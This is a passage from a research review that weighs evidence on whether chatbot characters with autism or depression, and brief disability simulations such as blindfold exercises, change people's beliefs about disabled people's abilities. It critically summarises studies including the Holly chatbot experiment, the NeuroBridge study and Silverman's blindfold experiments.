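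Children's results vary with the task. *Some (but not all) Pragmatic Inferences are Difficult for Autistic Children* (Petit, Geoffray Cassar and Baltazar, 2025) compared 23 autistic children with 237 non-autistic children, all between six and eleven. In one task, the children heard stories that used an unfamiliar metaphor, such as "the fountain" for a crying baby, and chose the picture that showed what had happened. Autistic children chose correctly 49% of the time and non-autistic children 44%, which is not a meaningful difference. Nearly all the errors were literal readings, so taking a new metaphor literally is common at this age, whether or not a child is autistic.

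The other task tested how children understood the word "some". The children saw five plates on a tablet, each with a banana, and heard "I want some plates to have a banana." Taken literally, the request requires no change, because if all the plates have a banana then some do. But people usually say "some" to mean "not all", and a child who understood it that way would take a banana away. Non-autistic children did so 79% of the time and autistic children 65%.

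The results surprised the researchers, who had expected autistic children to do worse on the metaphors and equally well on "some". Petit and colleagues suggest that the metaphor task guided the children with a direct question and a set of pictures, while with the plates, the children had to notice the hidden meaning themselves. The researchers thought of this explanation after seeing the data, and nobody has tested it directly. If it is right, a question like "Do you mean X or Y?" helps an autistic person in the same way the pictures helped the children, by putting the possible meanings side by side.

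Autistic people may also want to be more certain before they answer. Petit and colleagues describe later work by Wilson and Bishop in which autistic adults were much more likely than non-autistic adults to answer "I don't know" to questions about implied meaning. When that option was not available, they mostly answered as non-autistic adults did. Many of them had apparently seen the usual interpretation but did not want to commit to it.

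Caution doesn't seem to explain everything, though. *Stage 2 registered report*, an experiment on whether autistic adults prefer certainty in conversation, found that they were less confident about implied meanings and also chose the usual interpretation less often. A grammar test in a similar format showed no significant difference.

These experiments make the claim about preference plausible, and Petit and colleagues note that autistic people report taking language literally. But neither the experiments nor these reports show what share of autistic people prefer literal wording. For a character, the evidence favours the behaviour that NeuroBridge's autistic advisers recommended. A character who sees two meanings and asks which one is intended matches these results more closely than one who thinks a colleague with "a chip on their shoulder" has a real chip there.

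### Literal reading and intelligence

The NeuroBridge participant who called the character's text comprehension "a bit below average" was partly right about this kind of comprehension. When Wilson and Bishop asked adults what a speaker was implying, autistic adults scored lower on average than non-autistic adults. But the autistic adults scored higher on vocabulary, averaging 14.5 correct answers out of 25 compared with 12.1. A character that misses hints but knows more words than the user would be more realistic than one that is generally slow.

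Wilson and Bishop also gave the autistic adults a short test of general ability, with puzzles involving patterns, words, rotated shapes and sequences. They averaged 8.16 out of 16, almost the same as the 8.21 in a large online sample. The comparison is rough because that sample contained too many young college students to represent the population. The autistic volunteers were not representative either, since they came from support groups and a research charity, and most were diagnosed as adults.

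Wilson and Bishop combined several tests, including the one on implied meaning, into a single measure of understanding communication. Among the autistic adults, its correlation with general ability was 0.30, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. General ability therefore accounted for only about 9% of the variation in their scores.

Literal interpretation is still somewhat related to intelligence, which is consistent with Morsanyi and colleagues' finding that the metaphor gap shrinks at high intelligence. Some autistic people also have an intellectual disability, which may explain a particular misunderstanding. But a user cannot infer someone's intelligence from a literal reply. The children in Petit and colleagues' experiment had an average verbal IQ of 107, slightly above the general average of 100, and were still less likely to read "some" as "not all".

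### How people read emojis

The NeuroBridge study did not settle whether simple emojis such as a thumbs-up or a fire confuse autistic people. Experiments on emojis have mostly used faces. They show a small average difference between autistic and non-autistic people, but non-autistic people also often disagree with each other.

In *Emoji Identification and Emoji Effects on Sentence Emotionality in ASD-Diagnosed Adults*, Hand, Kennedy and colleagues (2022) asked 31 autistic and 57 non-autistic adults to label each of twelve emoji faces with one of six words: happy, disgusted, fearful, sad, surprised or angry. Autistic adults chose the expected word 78% of the time and non-autistic adults 86%, a difference of about one emoji in twelve.

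The groups did equally well on the happy, disgusted and angry faces, so the difference came from the sad, fearful and surprised ones. Non-autistic adults also chose something other than the expected answer about one time in seven, even though they had only six words to choose from and no surrounding message. Disgust was the hardest emotion overall, and non-autistic people who missed it usually chose anger.

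Answers are better described as "expected" than "correct", because the researchers decided which emotion each face showed. Where no emoji had an official label for an emotion, they picked one with suitable features, such as lowered eyebrows. Hand and colleagues suggest that some autistic people may use these emojis differently in their own messages. If so, a different answer would not necessarily mean that the person failed to recognise an emotion.

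A second experiment tested whether emojis change the meaning of a sentence. Hand and colleagues added happy or sad faces to neutral sentences and asked 24 autistic and 37 non-autistic adults to rate the sentences from −3 (very negative) to +3 (very positive). Both groups took the emojis into account. Happy faces had the same effect on both, but sad faces affected the autistic adults slightly more. Their average rating was −0.95, compared with −0.71 for the non-autistic adults.

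Some of the difference may come from alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying one's own feelings. Hand and colleagues cite estimates that it affects about half of autistic people and a tenth of the general population. *The Conceptualization, Experience, and Recognition of Emotion in Autism* found that, after accounting for alexithymia, autistic and non-autistic adults did not differ in how well they understood emotion concepts. A character that misreads every sad face could therefore attribute to autism a difficulty that many autistic people do not have.

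Neither experiment settles the question about the thumbs-up and fire emojis. Deciding whether a fire emoji is sincere praise or sarcasm is a different task from recognising a sad face, because it requires knowing the sender and perhaps what their friends currently find funny. But even for simple faces, one in seven answers from non-autistic people didn't match the expected one, so designers shouldn't assume that non-autistic readers agree about symbols with several meanings. To show that an emoji is especially confusing for autistic people, researchers would have to give the same message to both groups.

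### Do autistic and non-autistic people misread each other?

Most of these tests treat the non-autistic answer as the standard. The double empathy problem suggests also testing how well autistic people communicate with each other. If autistic people are bad at communicating in general, two of them together should do worst of all. If the trouble comes from a mismatch between autistic and non-autistic people, two autistic people should do about as well as two non-autistic people, and a mixed pair should do worse than either.

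*Autistic peer-to-peer information transfer is highly effective* (Crompton, Ropar and colleagues, 2020) used a version of the game of telephone to test how well autistic and non-autistic adults pass on information. A researcher told a story to the first person in a chain of eight, and each person retold it to the next. The 72 participants formed three autistic chains, three non-autistic chains and three in which autistic and non-autistic people alternated. The autistic chains preserved about as much detail as the non-autistic ones, but the mixed chains lost it faster. People in the mixed chains also found the interaction less comfortable and friendly.

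The result became popular evidence for the double empathy problem, but three chains of each kind is very few. People can pass on only what they heard from the person before them, so one forgetful participant near the start of a mixed chain could spoil a third of the data for the mixed chains.

In 2025, Crompton and a larger team published a repeat of the experiment with 311 people. This time the mixed chains did not lose more information than the others. The University of Edinburgh's *Study sheds light on how autistic people communicate* (2025) describes autistic and non-autistic people as communicating differently but just as successfully. The larger, more diverse sample might explain the change, but the original difference may also have been due to chance. Either way, the 2020 finding is no longer good evidence that information gets lost between autistic and non-autistic people.

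The difference in rapport held up better. Edinburgh Neuroscience's *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people* (2025) reports that mixed pairs again had lower rapport. Non-autistic people preferred interacting with each other, and autistic people preferred learning from other autistic people. Rapport was better when participants knew whether their partner was autistic.

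These findings support a narrower version of the double empathy problem, in which an autistic and a non-autistic person may enjoy their conversation less but understand each other no less. Hand and colleagues cite two other experiments in which non-autistic people had difficulty judging autistic people's emotional expressions, which suggests that misreading can go in both directions. The story experiments also count against the view that autistic communication is generally defective, because neither found that autistic people were worse at passing information to each other.

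Crompton concludes in *It seems that it is not just whether someone is Autistic* that whether an interaction succeeds depends on more than a diagnosis. This is a reason not to make every mixed exchange in a simulated conversation go wrong, and to let some feel awkward even though both people have understood every word. But retelling a story involves few of the hints and double meanings that trouble NeuroBridge's users, so these experiments cannot show how often real people like Julia and Mark would misunderstand each other.

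## Holly: a chatbot with depression and two weeks of measured attitudes

Haroon and colleagues asked NeuroBridge's users about autism only after they had talked to the character. In *From Interaction to Attitude*, Song, Jamieson and colleagues (2025) asked people the same questions before and after two weeks of daily chats with Holly, a chatbot that plays a university student with depression. By the end, participants were less afraid of Holly and more willing to live or work alongside someone like her. It is much less certain that Holly caused these changes, or that they extend to other people with depression.

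### The contact hypothesis

In 1954 the psychologist Gordon Allport proposed the contact hypothesis, which holds that contact between two groups reduces prejudice when the groups have equal status, share a goal, cooperate to reach it, and have the support of authorities, laws or customs. Later research found that contact works better under these conditions but can help without them, as long as people experience it as positive, according to *AI-driven digital humans for E-contact* (Manfredi, Puzella and colleagues, 2025). Rizvi and colleagues note that negative contact increases prejudice. In *Can Intergroup Contact in Virtual Reality (VR) Reduce Stigmatization* (Stelzmann, Toth and Schieferdecker, 2021), a virtual-reality encounter with a person with schizophrenia reduced stigma only among participants who liked that person.

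Contact with a group can teach people about it, make them less anxious about it, and increase their empathy. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) cites a large meta-analysis in which lower anxiety and greater empathy mattered more than knowledge.

Liking one member of a group doesn't necessarily change anyone's opinion of the rest. Psychologists disagree about how to make the good impression spread to the whole group. Some want to play down group membership so that people get to know each other as individuals, while others want to keep it visible because otherwise attitudes may improve only towards that one person. Manfredi and colleagues describe evidence that prejudice falls most when the other person is both pleasant and typical of their group. But emphasising the group can also make people more anxious and more aware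 of what divides them.

Anyone designing a disabled character faces a trade-off. If users see Holly as a typical person with depression, both their warmth towards her and any mistaken beliefs they form about what she can do are more likely to extend to others with the condition.

Chatbots appeal to researchers mainly for practical reasons. Song and colleagues point out that online meetings between real people take a lot of time and can expose people with a mental illness to more stigma. Recorded videos avoid these problems, but viewers cannot talk to the person on screen. A chatbot can reply at any hour, and hurtful remarks to it do not hurt a real person with depression.

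The Holly experiment builds on a study by some of the same researchers. *Exploring Effects of Chatbot-based Social Contact on Reducing Mental Illness Stigma* (Lee, Cui and colleagues, 2023) compared a chatbot that told stories about mental illness in the first person, one that told them in the third person, and a web survey. Compared with the survey group, users of both chatbots became less likely to hold people responsible for their own mental illness and more willing to help them. Users of the first-person chatbot also became less fearful and wanted less social distance. This suggests that it helps if the chatbot plays the person with the illness, though the stories were scripted and users had little to do except respond to them.

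### Two weeks with Holly

Song and colleagues wanted to know whether working with Holly would have more effect than listening to her. They divided 84 university students, none of whom reported a current mental illness, into three groups. All the students chatted with Holly on Telegram for 10 to 20 minutes a day. The chatbot told them at the start that it was not human.

Every other day, Holly told a short story about how depression affected her studies, job or relationships. In one, she used to serve five or six restaurant tables at once but could now manage only one. She then asked whether the user had had similar experiences or could suggest anything. The next day, she asked follow-up questions about the story.

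After each story, one group read a passage about mental illness from the US National Institutes of Health, and Holly gave them the main point. Another group summarised the same passages with Holly. One partner wrote a summary, the other suggested corrections, and then they swapped roles. The last group also wrote summaries with Holly, but their passages were about sleep.

A script controlled the stories and the general course of the conversation. GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the original ChatGPT, wrote Holly's more spontaneous replies and her share of the summarising. Its instructions described Holly as a college student who had been through a tough time with depression, and called for friendly replies of fewer than 40 words. The mixture mostly worked, though the researchers found three replies in which Holly dropped the role and described herself as an AI.

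Participants answered a questionnaire before and after the two weeks. Seven questions measured social distance, for example by asking how they would feel about renting a room to "someone like Holly", working with her, or leaving their children with her for a few hours. Total scores on these questions could range from 0 to 21, and a lower score meant less stigma. Other questions used a nine-point scale to measure fear, perceived danger, blame, and support for forcing Holly to take medication, enter treatment, or live in a group home.

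Six participants missed too many daily tasks, which left 78 for the analysis.

### What changed

| Group | People | Social distance, before and after | Support for coercion, before and after | Holly's intelligence, rated afterwards (1 to 7) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read about mental illness | 25 | 11.50 → 8.54 | 4.12 → 3.32 | 4.98 |
| Worked with Holly on mental illness | 27 | 11.58 → 8.92 | 5.17 → 4.41 | 5.59 |
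| Worked with Holly on sleep | 26 | 11.45 → 9.00 | 4.17 → 4.65 | 5.51 |

Social distance fell by between 2.5 and 3 points in every group, or about 0.4 points per question. Participants also saw Holly as less frightening and dangerous, and were less inclined to avoid her or keep her away from the community. (In the appendix, the labels on the social-distance scale are the wrong way round, which would turn the improvement into a decline. This is probably a misprint, because the other results also show stigma falling.)

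Cooperation seems to have made no difference to social distance, although groups of about 26 people are too small to rule out a modest benefit. The group that only read improved slightly more than the other two, but the differences were not statistically significant. Song and colleagues nevertheless conclude that cooperation was more effective than simply giving people information, which is true of how participants felt about the chatbot. Participants expressed empathy in 58% of their replies to Holly's stories when they worked with her on mental illness and 49% when they worked with her on sleep, compared with 39% in the reading group. In interviews, those who cooperated with Holly were also more likely to describe her as an equal, so the cooperative version came closer to Allport's conditions.

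Most worryingly, support for coercion rose from 4.17 to 4.65 among participants who worked on sleep. The researchers suggest this may be because these participants had read nothing about recovery, or because they concluded from Holly's good work that she could control her illness and was therefore responsible for it.

The lack of information about recovery is a plausible cause. In *Innovative Technology–Based Interventions to Reduce Stigma Toward People With Mental Illness*, Rodríguez-Rivas, Cangas and colleagues (2022) reviewed one intervention that increased stigma by simulating hallucinations, and suspected that this happened because it focused on symptoms instead of recovery. The explanation about competence is less convincing. Holly did the same kind of work with the group that summarised passages on mental illness, yet that group's support for coercion fell. Believing that someone is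 capable would also be a strange reason to want to force her into a group home.

But the half-point rise in support for coercion among the 26 people who worked on sleep could well be chance. The significant test result for coercion concerned differences between the groups with both questionnaires taken together. Average support across the two was about 3.7 in the reading group, 4.8 among those who worked on mental illness and 4.4 among those who worked on sleep. The mental illness group had the highest average even though its support fell. To show that the sleep material had a different effect, the researchers would have needed to test whether the change over time differed between the groups, and they report no such result.

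There is even less evidence that blame increased. Song and colleagues write in their discussion that the sleep group became more inclined to blame Holly, but they report no before-and-after averages for blame. The only sign of a difference in their results is a figure caption that lists blame and coercion as varying between groups. In the interviews, participants in all three groups were about equally likely to attribute Holly's situation to something within her control, though those who had worked on mental illness were more likely to mention outside causes as well. Without the averages, the claim about blame should not count as a finding.

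### What Holly's work suggested about her ability

Participants who worked with Holly rated her as more intelligent than did those who only read what she sent them. The difference was a little over half a point on a seven-point scale, or roughly two-thirds of a standard deviation. The score averaged four ratings, including how knowledgeable, competent and responsible she seemed.

All three groups heard the same stories about Holly's depression, but they differed in whether she had a chance to do something well in front of them. One participant who worked with her praised her accurate summaries and constructive feedback. In NeuroBridge, the character's main job is to interpret deliberately ambiguous messages, so users mostly see that character doing the task she is most likely to struggle with. A designer can therefore affect how able a character seems, without changing her condition, by choosing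 what she and the user do together.

Some participants found it hard to reconcile Holly's competence with her being able to manage only a single table. A woman in the sleep group concluded that Holly must lack confidence, because she worked without mistakes but felt inferior when she talked about her colleagues. Others doubted that she wanted to get better. One man said she seemed like a tutor, and some of his group thought this was unusual for a person with a mental illness.

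That last reaction is a stereotype. Many people with depression are good at their jobs, and some teach for a living. Song and colleagues recommend aligning characters more closely with what the public expects of the group while taking care not to reinforce stereotypes, but these aims can conflict. If Holly had written muddled summaries, she would have seemed more consistent to these users, and she would also have confirmed their belief that depression makes people incompetent.

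Holly's excellent summaries may not be realistic either. Depression often makes it hard to concentrate, and the description participants read before meeting her mentioned this. A language model, which doesn't get tired or distracted, wrote the summaries. This may be another case of Yuan and colleagues' "competence paradox", in which a model cannot unlearn what it has learned.

For the same reason, it is unclear whose intelligence participants were rating. They knew that Holly was a chatbot and may have been impressed by the software. In NeuroBridge, a user might mistake a software fault for a limitation of autistic people. With Holly, a user might attribute the model's skill to a person with depression, or only to the model.

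Participants who worked on sleep thought Holly was more intelligent than the reading group did, but their social-distance scores suggest that they became no more willing to work with someone like her or recommend her for a job. The experiment therefore shows that a shared task can improve users' opinion of a character's ability. It does not show whether the task changes their opinion of other people's ability, because the questionnaire did not ask how capable people with depression are in general.

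### Did Holly reduce stigma?

Social distance fell by 0.6 to 0.9 standard deviations, which is a large change. *We Matter*, a study of storytelling in Asian American communities, cites research that found conversations with real people who have a mental illness tend to have small to medium effects on stigma. The comparison is rough, because a before-and-after change includes the effects of everything else that happened in between. But it would be surprising if a GPT-3.5 chatbot reduced stigma more than meeting someone with a mental illness, and the way the researchers measured attitudes could account for some of the improvement.

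Before the first questionnaire, participants read a short description of Holly, who was upset and angry, couldn't do much around the house, and had thoughts of harming herself. Before the second, Song and colleagues gave them no description and asked them to rely on the impression they had formed over two weeks, during which Holly had been friendly, thanked them for their advice and praised their summaries. A participant could reasonably be less afraid of this Holly than of the one in the description without having changed their mind about depression.

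Holly's own questions may also have influenced the answers. On one of the days between stories, she asked whether the user would want her as a teammate for school projects, and few people would say no to her. About a week later, users were asked in the questionnaire how they would feel about working with someone like Holly. Those who had already agreed to be her teammate had a reason to answer consistently.

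Song and colleagues had no group that answered both questionnaires without talking to a chatbot, so they cannot separate these effects from the effect of contact. They considered a group that would read about sleep without cooperating, but left it out because earlier research suggested it would not reduce stigma. That was a reason to include the group, because if its stigma had also fallen by three points, neither cooperation nor information about mental illness could have been the cause.

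Lee and colleagues' earlier study did have a comparison group who never used a chatbot. Its results make a real effect more believable, but they cannot show how much of the improvement in attitudes in the Holly study was real.

The wording of the questions limits the result further. The social-distance questions were about "someone like Holly", and many others were about Holly herself, such as whether participants would feel unsafe around her. The researchers chose this wording to make her story feel more real. They acknowledge that attitudes towards people with mental illness in general might have changed less, and cite earlier work that found weaker results when the questions covered the whole group. Participants might also have taken "someone like Holly" to mean a polite student who is good at summarising. They could become happy to rent a room to that person but still be reluctant to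 rent one to a stranger with depression.

### Trials with stronger comparisons

Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure is not destigmatization*, describe the research on chatbots built to reduce mental-health stigma as small but coherent, and warn against assuming that AI reduces stigma in general. The coherence is less reassuring because three of the four studies they cite, including the one with Holly, share several authors, and independent teams have added little so far.

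Tang and colleagues' NeuroWise experiment is one of the few to randomly assign people to different versions of a conversation with a disabled character and measure their attitudes before and after. *I followed what felt right, not what I was told* (Taheri, El Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) reports another, with 160 American adults. Five days after a first test, 120 of them chatted with a disabled character played by GPT-4o, at a party or in an office. An AI "coach" privately gave some of them inclusive suggestions, such as asking what excited the character about a project. It gave others biased ones, such as hinting that the project might be too hard for her, and a third group had no coach. The other 40 people read a training module about ableism, or prejudice against disabled people.

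In both tests, participants read 20 short scenes involving a disabled person. Half contained a subtle slight, such as a colleague talking to the person as if they were a child. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how normal the disabled person would find the interaction and how that person would feel about it. Taheri and colleagues then subtracted the average rating for the scenes with slights from the average for the neutral ones, so a larger gap meant participants were better at telling the two kinds of scene apart.

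| What participants did | Change in gap: how normal the scene was | Change in gap: how the person would feel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chat with a biased coach | +0.85 | +0.67 |
| Chat with an inclusive coach | +0.45 | +0.48 |
| Chat without a coach | +0.28 | +0.39 |
| Reading | +0.03 | +0.38 |

Participants with the biased coach improved most. Many found its suggestions rude and ignored them, and rejecting bad advice may have made them more alert to similar remarks elsewhere. They also became more negative about the scenes overall.

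The chat without a coach is closest to an ordinary conversation with a character, but its advantage over reading is doubtful. Judgements of how normal the scenes were showed no statistically significant difference between the chat and reading. Taheri and colleagues report a significant advantage for the chat on feelings, but the averages of 0.39 and 0.38 are practically identical, so either the averages or the test must contain an error.

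Even a clear improvement would not answer the question about ability, because participants judged how a disabled person would react to a remark, not whether the remark was true. Someone can learn that it is insulting to tell a disabled colleague a project is too hard for her and still believe the project is too hard for her.

Clinical training would be a good place to look for changes in such beliefs, since trainees already practise on simulated psychiatric patients. Researchers have mostly studied the trainees' skills. *GenAI-Supported Virtual Patients in Health Care Education* reviewed 15 studies; 14 asked learners what they thought of the virtual patient, and 11 measured outcomes such as communication skills and clinical reasoning. *Effectiveness of AI-enhanced virtual patients for psychiatric interview training*, a meta-analysis, found improvements in interviewing, knowledge and confidence.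 In *Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Simulated Virtual Patient Platform*, Hassoulas, Williams and colleagues (2026) had medical students at Cardiff University talk to an AI patient with psychosis, and asked them before and after how confident they were at communicating and assessing risk. A student could gain confidence in assessing risk while coming to believe that most people with psychosis are dangerous.

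The best evidence that a character can change opinions of a whole group comes from politics. Lira Luttges and colleagues ran five experiments in which Americans could talk to a chatbot playing a typical supporter of the opposing party. In one, 679 Democrats spent ten minutes either talking to a "Republican" about the environment, debating cats and dogs with another chatbot, or playing Space Invaders. They then rated how warmly they felt towards Republicans in general, from 0 to 100. The average was 29.2 after talking to the "Republican" and about 17 after either of the others, so neither chatting to an AI nor passing the time can explain the difference.

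In a later experiment with 1,104 Democrats, a five-minute conversation raised warmth by almost 10 points compared with a chat about pets, but only about 1 point of this remained after a week. Holly's users had two weeks of contact, which might have a more lasting effect, but Song and colleagues did not question them again later.

Lira Luttges and colleagues also checked the character's accuracy. They asked 500 Democrats and Republicans for their own views on buying environmentally friendly products, then asked them to guess the views of a typical supporter of the other party. The Republican chatbot exaggerated Republicans' views, expressing less interest in green products than real Republicans did. But Democrats had expected Republicans to be even more opposed to these products, so their guesses became more accurate after they talked to the chatbot. This part of the research had no control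 group and is weaker evidence than the results on warmth.

By the same logic, a character who portrays a disability inaccurately can still improve the beliefs of a user whose beliefs are even less accurate. Someone who thinks that people with depression are dangerous could learn something from Holly, however unrealistic her summaries are. But a user who assumes that autistic colleagues understand most everyday idioms is already roughly right about many of them, and a character who misunderstands half of the user's messages could make that belief less accurate.

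## Disability simulations and television characters before chatbots

Some experiments on disability simulations, unlike the studies of NeuroBridge and Holly, had a comparison group that did not imitate an impairment. These experiments show that imitating an impairment for half an hour, in an exercise meant to build understanding, can lower people's opinion of what disabled people can do. Experiments with autistic characters in television and novels have had more favorable results, though the characters were all clever and male.

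### Half an hour under a blindfold

Arielle Silverman, a psychologist who has been blind since birth, took up the subject partly because of how strangers treated her. According to Lock's *When walking a mile in their shoes hurts, doesn't help*, Silverman had noticed that people who said they had met a blind person before tended to be more condescending than people who had not.

For her doctorate, Silverman ran two experiments with college students, which she published as *Stumbling in Their Shoes* (Silverman, Gwinn and Van Boven, 2015). She randomly chose which students wore a blindfold. The blindfolded students spent about 30 minutes on everyday tasks, such as filling a glass from a pitcher whose spout turned out to be closed, sorting coins by value and finding their way down a hallway. They had a cane for the hallway but no training in using it.

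Experiment 1 compared students who simulated blindness with students who imitated a different impairment, such as an amputation, and students who imitated none. Experiment 2 added students who only watched someone else simulate blindness. The group with a different impairment helps test another explanation, that any frustrating exercise might make people gloomy about disability in general. If that were the whole explanation, imitating an amputation should have lowered opinions of blind people too.

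Silverman (2017) explains in *The Impact of Disability Simulations* how she measured students' opinions of blind people's abilities. Students compared blind people with sighted people at activities such as teaching in an elementary school or living in their own home, on a scale from 1 (much worse) through 4 (equal) to 7 (much better). She added a few decoy activities, such as recognising voices, so that students could give blind people some high scores and feel freer to be honest about the rest. She also stayed away from the sessions because meeting a blind researcher might have changed the answers.

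Blindfolded students gave lower ratings than comparison students, by 0.55 standard deviations in Experiment 1 and 0.38 in Experiment 2. If the ratings follow bell curves, a randomly chosen blindfolded student would give a lower rating than a randomly chosen comparison student about 65% of the time in Experiment 1 and 61% in Experiment 2, compared with 50% if the blindfold had no effect.

In *The Perils of Playing Blind*, Silverman reports that 52% of the blindfolded students thought the average blind person was less able to live independently than the average sighted person, compared with 32% of the other students. The blindfold therefore seems to have led about one student in five to this view.

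This is much stronger evidence of a change in beliefs about ability than anything in the NeuroBridge study, but it has limits. The students answered right after taking off the blindfold, and their opinions may have recovered within a week. The experiments also didn't test whether those opinions were accurate. "The average blind person" covers people who lost their sight last month as well as people who have never seen, and some of them do need help at home. But the students who changed their minds did so on poor evidence, because a sighted student's trouble with a water pitcher shows little about what blind people can do.

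### Warmer feelings and more discomfort

Simulations can also make people kinder. Silverman describes a 1972 experiment by Clore and Jeffery in which students spent 25 minutes crossing their campus, either on foot or in a wheelchair. Those who used the wheelchair felt more empathy towards people with physical impairments and showed more interest in donating to accessibility groups. Four months later, they were still more likely to volunteer to help a disabled person when asked.

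Silverman thinks this kindness does harm, because many of the problems blind people face come from pity and overprotection rather than callousness. She retells the story of a preschool aide who tried out a wheelchair to understand a pupil with cerebral palsy. Afterwards, the aide began pushing the child's wheelchair and doing other things the child had already managed alone. This is only an anecdote, but it shows how someone could grow more sympathetic while becoming less helpful.

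*Crip For A Day* (Nario-Redmond, Gospodinov and Cobb, 2017) tested the exercises that campuses typically use at disability-awareness events. In the first experiment, 60 students were randomly assigned to read lips while wearing earplugs, collect their lunch in a wheelchair, or read text printed backwards as a crude imitation of dyslexia. In the second, 50 students in a laboratory tried to follow driving directions while wearing low-vision goggles, while wearing earplugs, and with the directions printed backwards. Both experiments included some students with disabilities.

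Everyone answered questions about their mood and attitudes before and after. In both experiments, students felt more confused, embarrassed and helpless after the simulation, and more vulnerable to becoming disabled. They also felt warmer towards disabled people, but their attitudes about interacting with them did not improve. In the laboratory those attitudes got worse, with students expressing more pity and more discomfort about interacting with disabled people. They were also no more willing than before to interview disabled students for a project on accessibility.

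Silverman (2017), in *Disability Simulations*, quotes two of the statements that students agreed with more after the exercises. One was "I am grateful that I don't have such a burden", and the other expressed dread of ending up like disabled people. Someone can hold both views and still feel a great deal of sympathy for them.

The results are weaker evidence about judgements of ability. Medical Xpress' *New research shows role-playing disability promotes distress, discomfort and disinterest* (2017) warns that brief imitation could lead people to underestimate what disabled people can do, but Nario-Redmond and colleagues did not measure this directly. They found that students in the laboratory rated themselves as less competent after simulating a disability.

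The first experiment randomly assigned students an impairment to imitate, but neither experiment had a group that skipped the simulations. Answering the same questions twice could therefore have contributed to the changes. It is less likely that students were trying to please the researchers, since few would assume that an awareness exercise was supposed to make them uncomfortable around disabled people.

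In the laboratory, frustration, guilt, anxiety and depression were strongest among students who interacted with disabled people less than once a month. People with little experience of the group being portrayed might therefore be most at risk, and NeuroBridge is meant for such people.

### Mistaking a beginner for an expert

Silverman's explanation starts with the impact bias, a tendency to overestimate how strongly and how long an event will affect us. People who imagine winning the lottery expect to be happier five years later than actual winners are. People who imagine losing their sight overestimate how unhappy they would be, because they think about the frightening first days and forget that they would learn new ways of doing things.

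A blindfold gives a student a vivid sense of the first days of blindness. The student spills water while pouring it, then uses that experience to guess how well a blind person could keep house. But a blind adult has had years to learn how to pour water, and someone born blind never lost their sight.

Silverman and colleagues tested part of this explanation in Experiment 2. They asked students to imagine going blind and to draw a graph of how limited they would be over the next three years. Nearly everyone expected to be extremely limited at the start (9 or 10 out of 10). Students who had been blindfolded drew a slower recovery than the other students and expected to be more limited after three years.

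This fits the theory well, because the groups agreed about the first day but not about the years that followed. It doesn't prove that students' pessimism about adapting caused their low ratings of blind people, since a bad half-hour could have caused both.

The blindfolded students also thought blind people felt more fear, confusion and distress in daily life, the same feelings the students had just had under the blindfold. Silverman contrasts this with a survey of 500 blind adults, whose average life satisfaction was well above the middle of the scale.

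If inexperience is the problem, teaching people some skills should help. Silverman and other colleagues tried this with students of occupational and physical therapy. The students learned to move from a chair into a wheelchair and cross the room, then made a sandwich with their weaker hand and some assistive tools. The researchers made the tasks easy enough for beginners to complete. Silverman reports that afterwards the students believed people who cannot walk, or cannot use their dominant hand, see themselves as happier and healthier than the students had previously thought.

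The answers changed in the direction the theory predicts. But she describes only a before-and-after comparison, and the questions were about happiness and health. A student could decide that people with paraplegia are happy and still doubt that they could do a demanding job.

### The case for simulating barriers

Defenders of simulations say the usual exercises teach the medical model of disability. If a sighted person puts on a blindfold and cannot use a website, the blindfold looks like the cause. Under the social model, the cause is that the designer put essential information in pictures without describing them in text.

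In *Disability-related Simulations*, Burgstahler and Doe suggest an exercise that shows how a website's design can cause difficulty. Participants turn off images in their web browser, which leaves roughly the text that a blind person's screen-reading software would speak, and then visit one site that still makes sense and one that doesn't. The simulated impairment is the same on both sites, so it cannot explain why one is so much harder to use. Silverman makes a similar recommendation, and says that without an accessible version for comparison, people find it hard to see that the difficulty comes from the design.

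Burgstahler and Doe's main evidence is a wheelchair exercise that the management professor David Pfeiffer, a wheelchair user, ran with his students. One student at a time used the wheelchair to enter buildings, take the elevator and eat in the cafeteria, while the others watched how people reacted. Passers-by criticised the observers for not helping. After reading four years of student journals, Pfeiffer concluded that attitudes had improved and that students had learned how much people patronise wheelchair users.

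The exercise seems like a good one, but the students' journals are weak evidence that it changed their attitudes. They were writing for a course whose professor used a wheelchair, which gave them a reason to sound enlightened. Their regular contact with him may also have changed their views more than the exercise did. A comparison class with the same professor but no wheelchair exercise would have separated his influence from the effect of the exercise.

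*Meta-analysis of studies on the impact of mobility disability simulation programs* (Ma and Mak, 2022) pooled 12 articles on simulations of mobility impairments, mostly using wheelchairs, and found more mixed results. On average, stereotypes hardly changed straight after the exercise (−0.01 standard deviations, where negative numbers mean more stereotyping). Participants' views on social inclusion improved slightly, by 0.24 standard deviations, but their negative emotions rose sharply.

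Programmes that lasted an hour or less increased stereotyping by 0.65 standard deviations, while longer ones had almost no effect. This would fit Silverman's theory, since a longer programme gives people more time to adapt. But only two studies tested programmes that short, and the differences between short and long programmes were not statistically significant. Ma and Mak point out that an earlier meta-analysis, which covered other impairments too, found the largest improvements in attitudes from simulations under 30 minutes.

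In three samples that researchers questioned again later, stereotypes were 0.57 standard deviations lower than before the simulation. Ma and Mak suggest that people may need time to make sense of the experience. But with so few samples and mostly weak designs, it is safest to conclude that simulations do not always increase stereotyping and that nobody knows how long an increase or decrease lasts.

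Ma and Mak recommend introducing participants to the social model, but they did not compare programmes with and without it, so their results do not show that it works. They examined two related features, a disabled facilitator and a discussion afterwards, and neither made a statistically significant difference. Each group of studies was again very small.

Another approach replaces the simulation with an inspection of real streets led by disabled people. Hicks, Traci and Korb (2022), in *Sympathy vs. Empathy*, planned to run both kinds of event and compare their effects on attitudes. Their community advisers, who included disabled people, objected that the simulation would be unethical. The researchers instead surveyed 12 people who had taken part in one or both kinds of event. Participants associated simulations with embarrassment and stigma, and inspections with practical improvements and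 a sense of empowerment. The survey explains why disabled people might prefer inspections, but it cannot show that inspections improve anyone's beliefs about ability.

The social-model defence is therefore plausible but largely untested. NeuroBridge already uses a version of the idea, since its feedback traces a misunderstanding to an ambiguous message and offers a clearer one. The browser exercise suggests that it could also show Julia's replies to both messages side by side, so that users see her answer the clear one without trouble.

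### Autistic characters in television and novels

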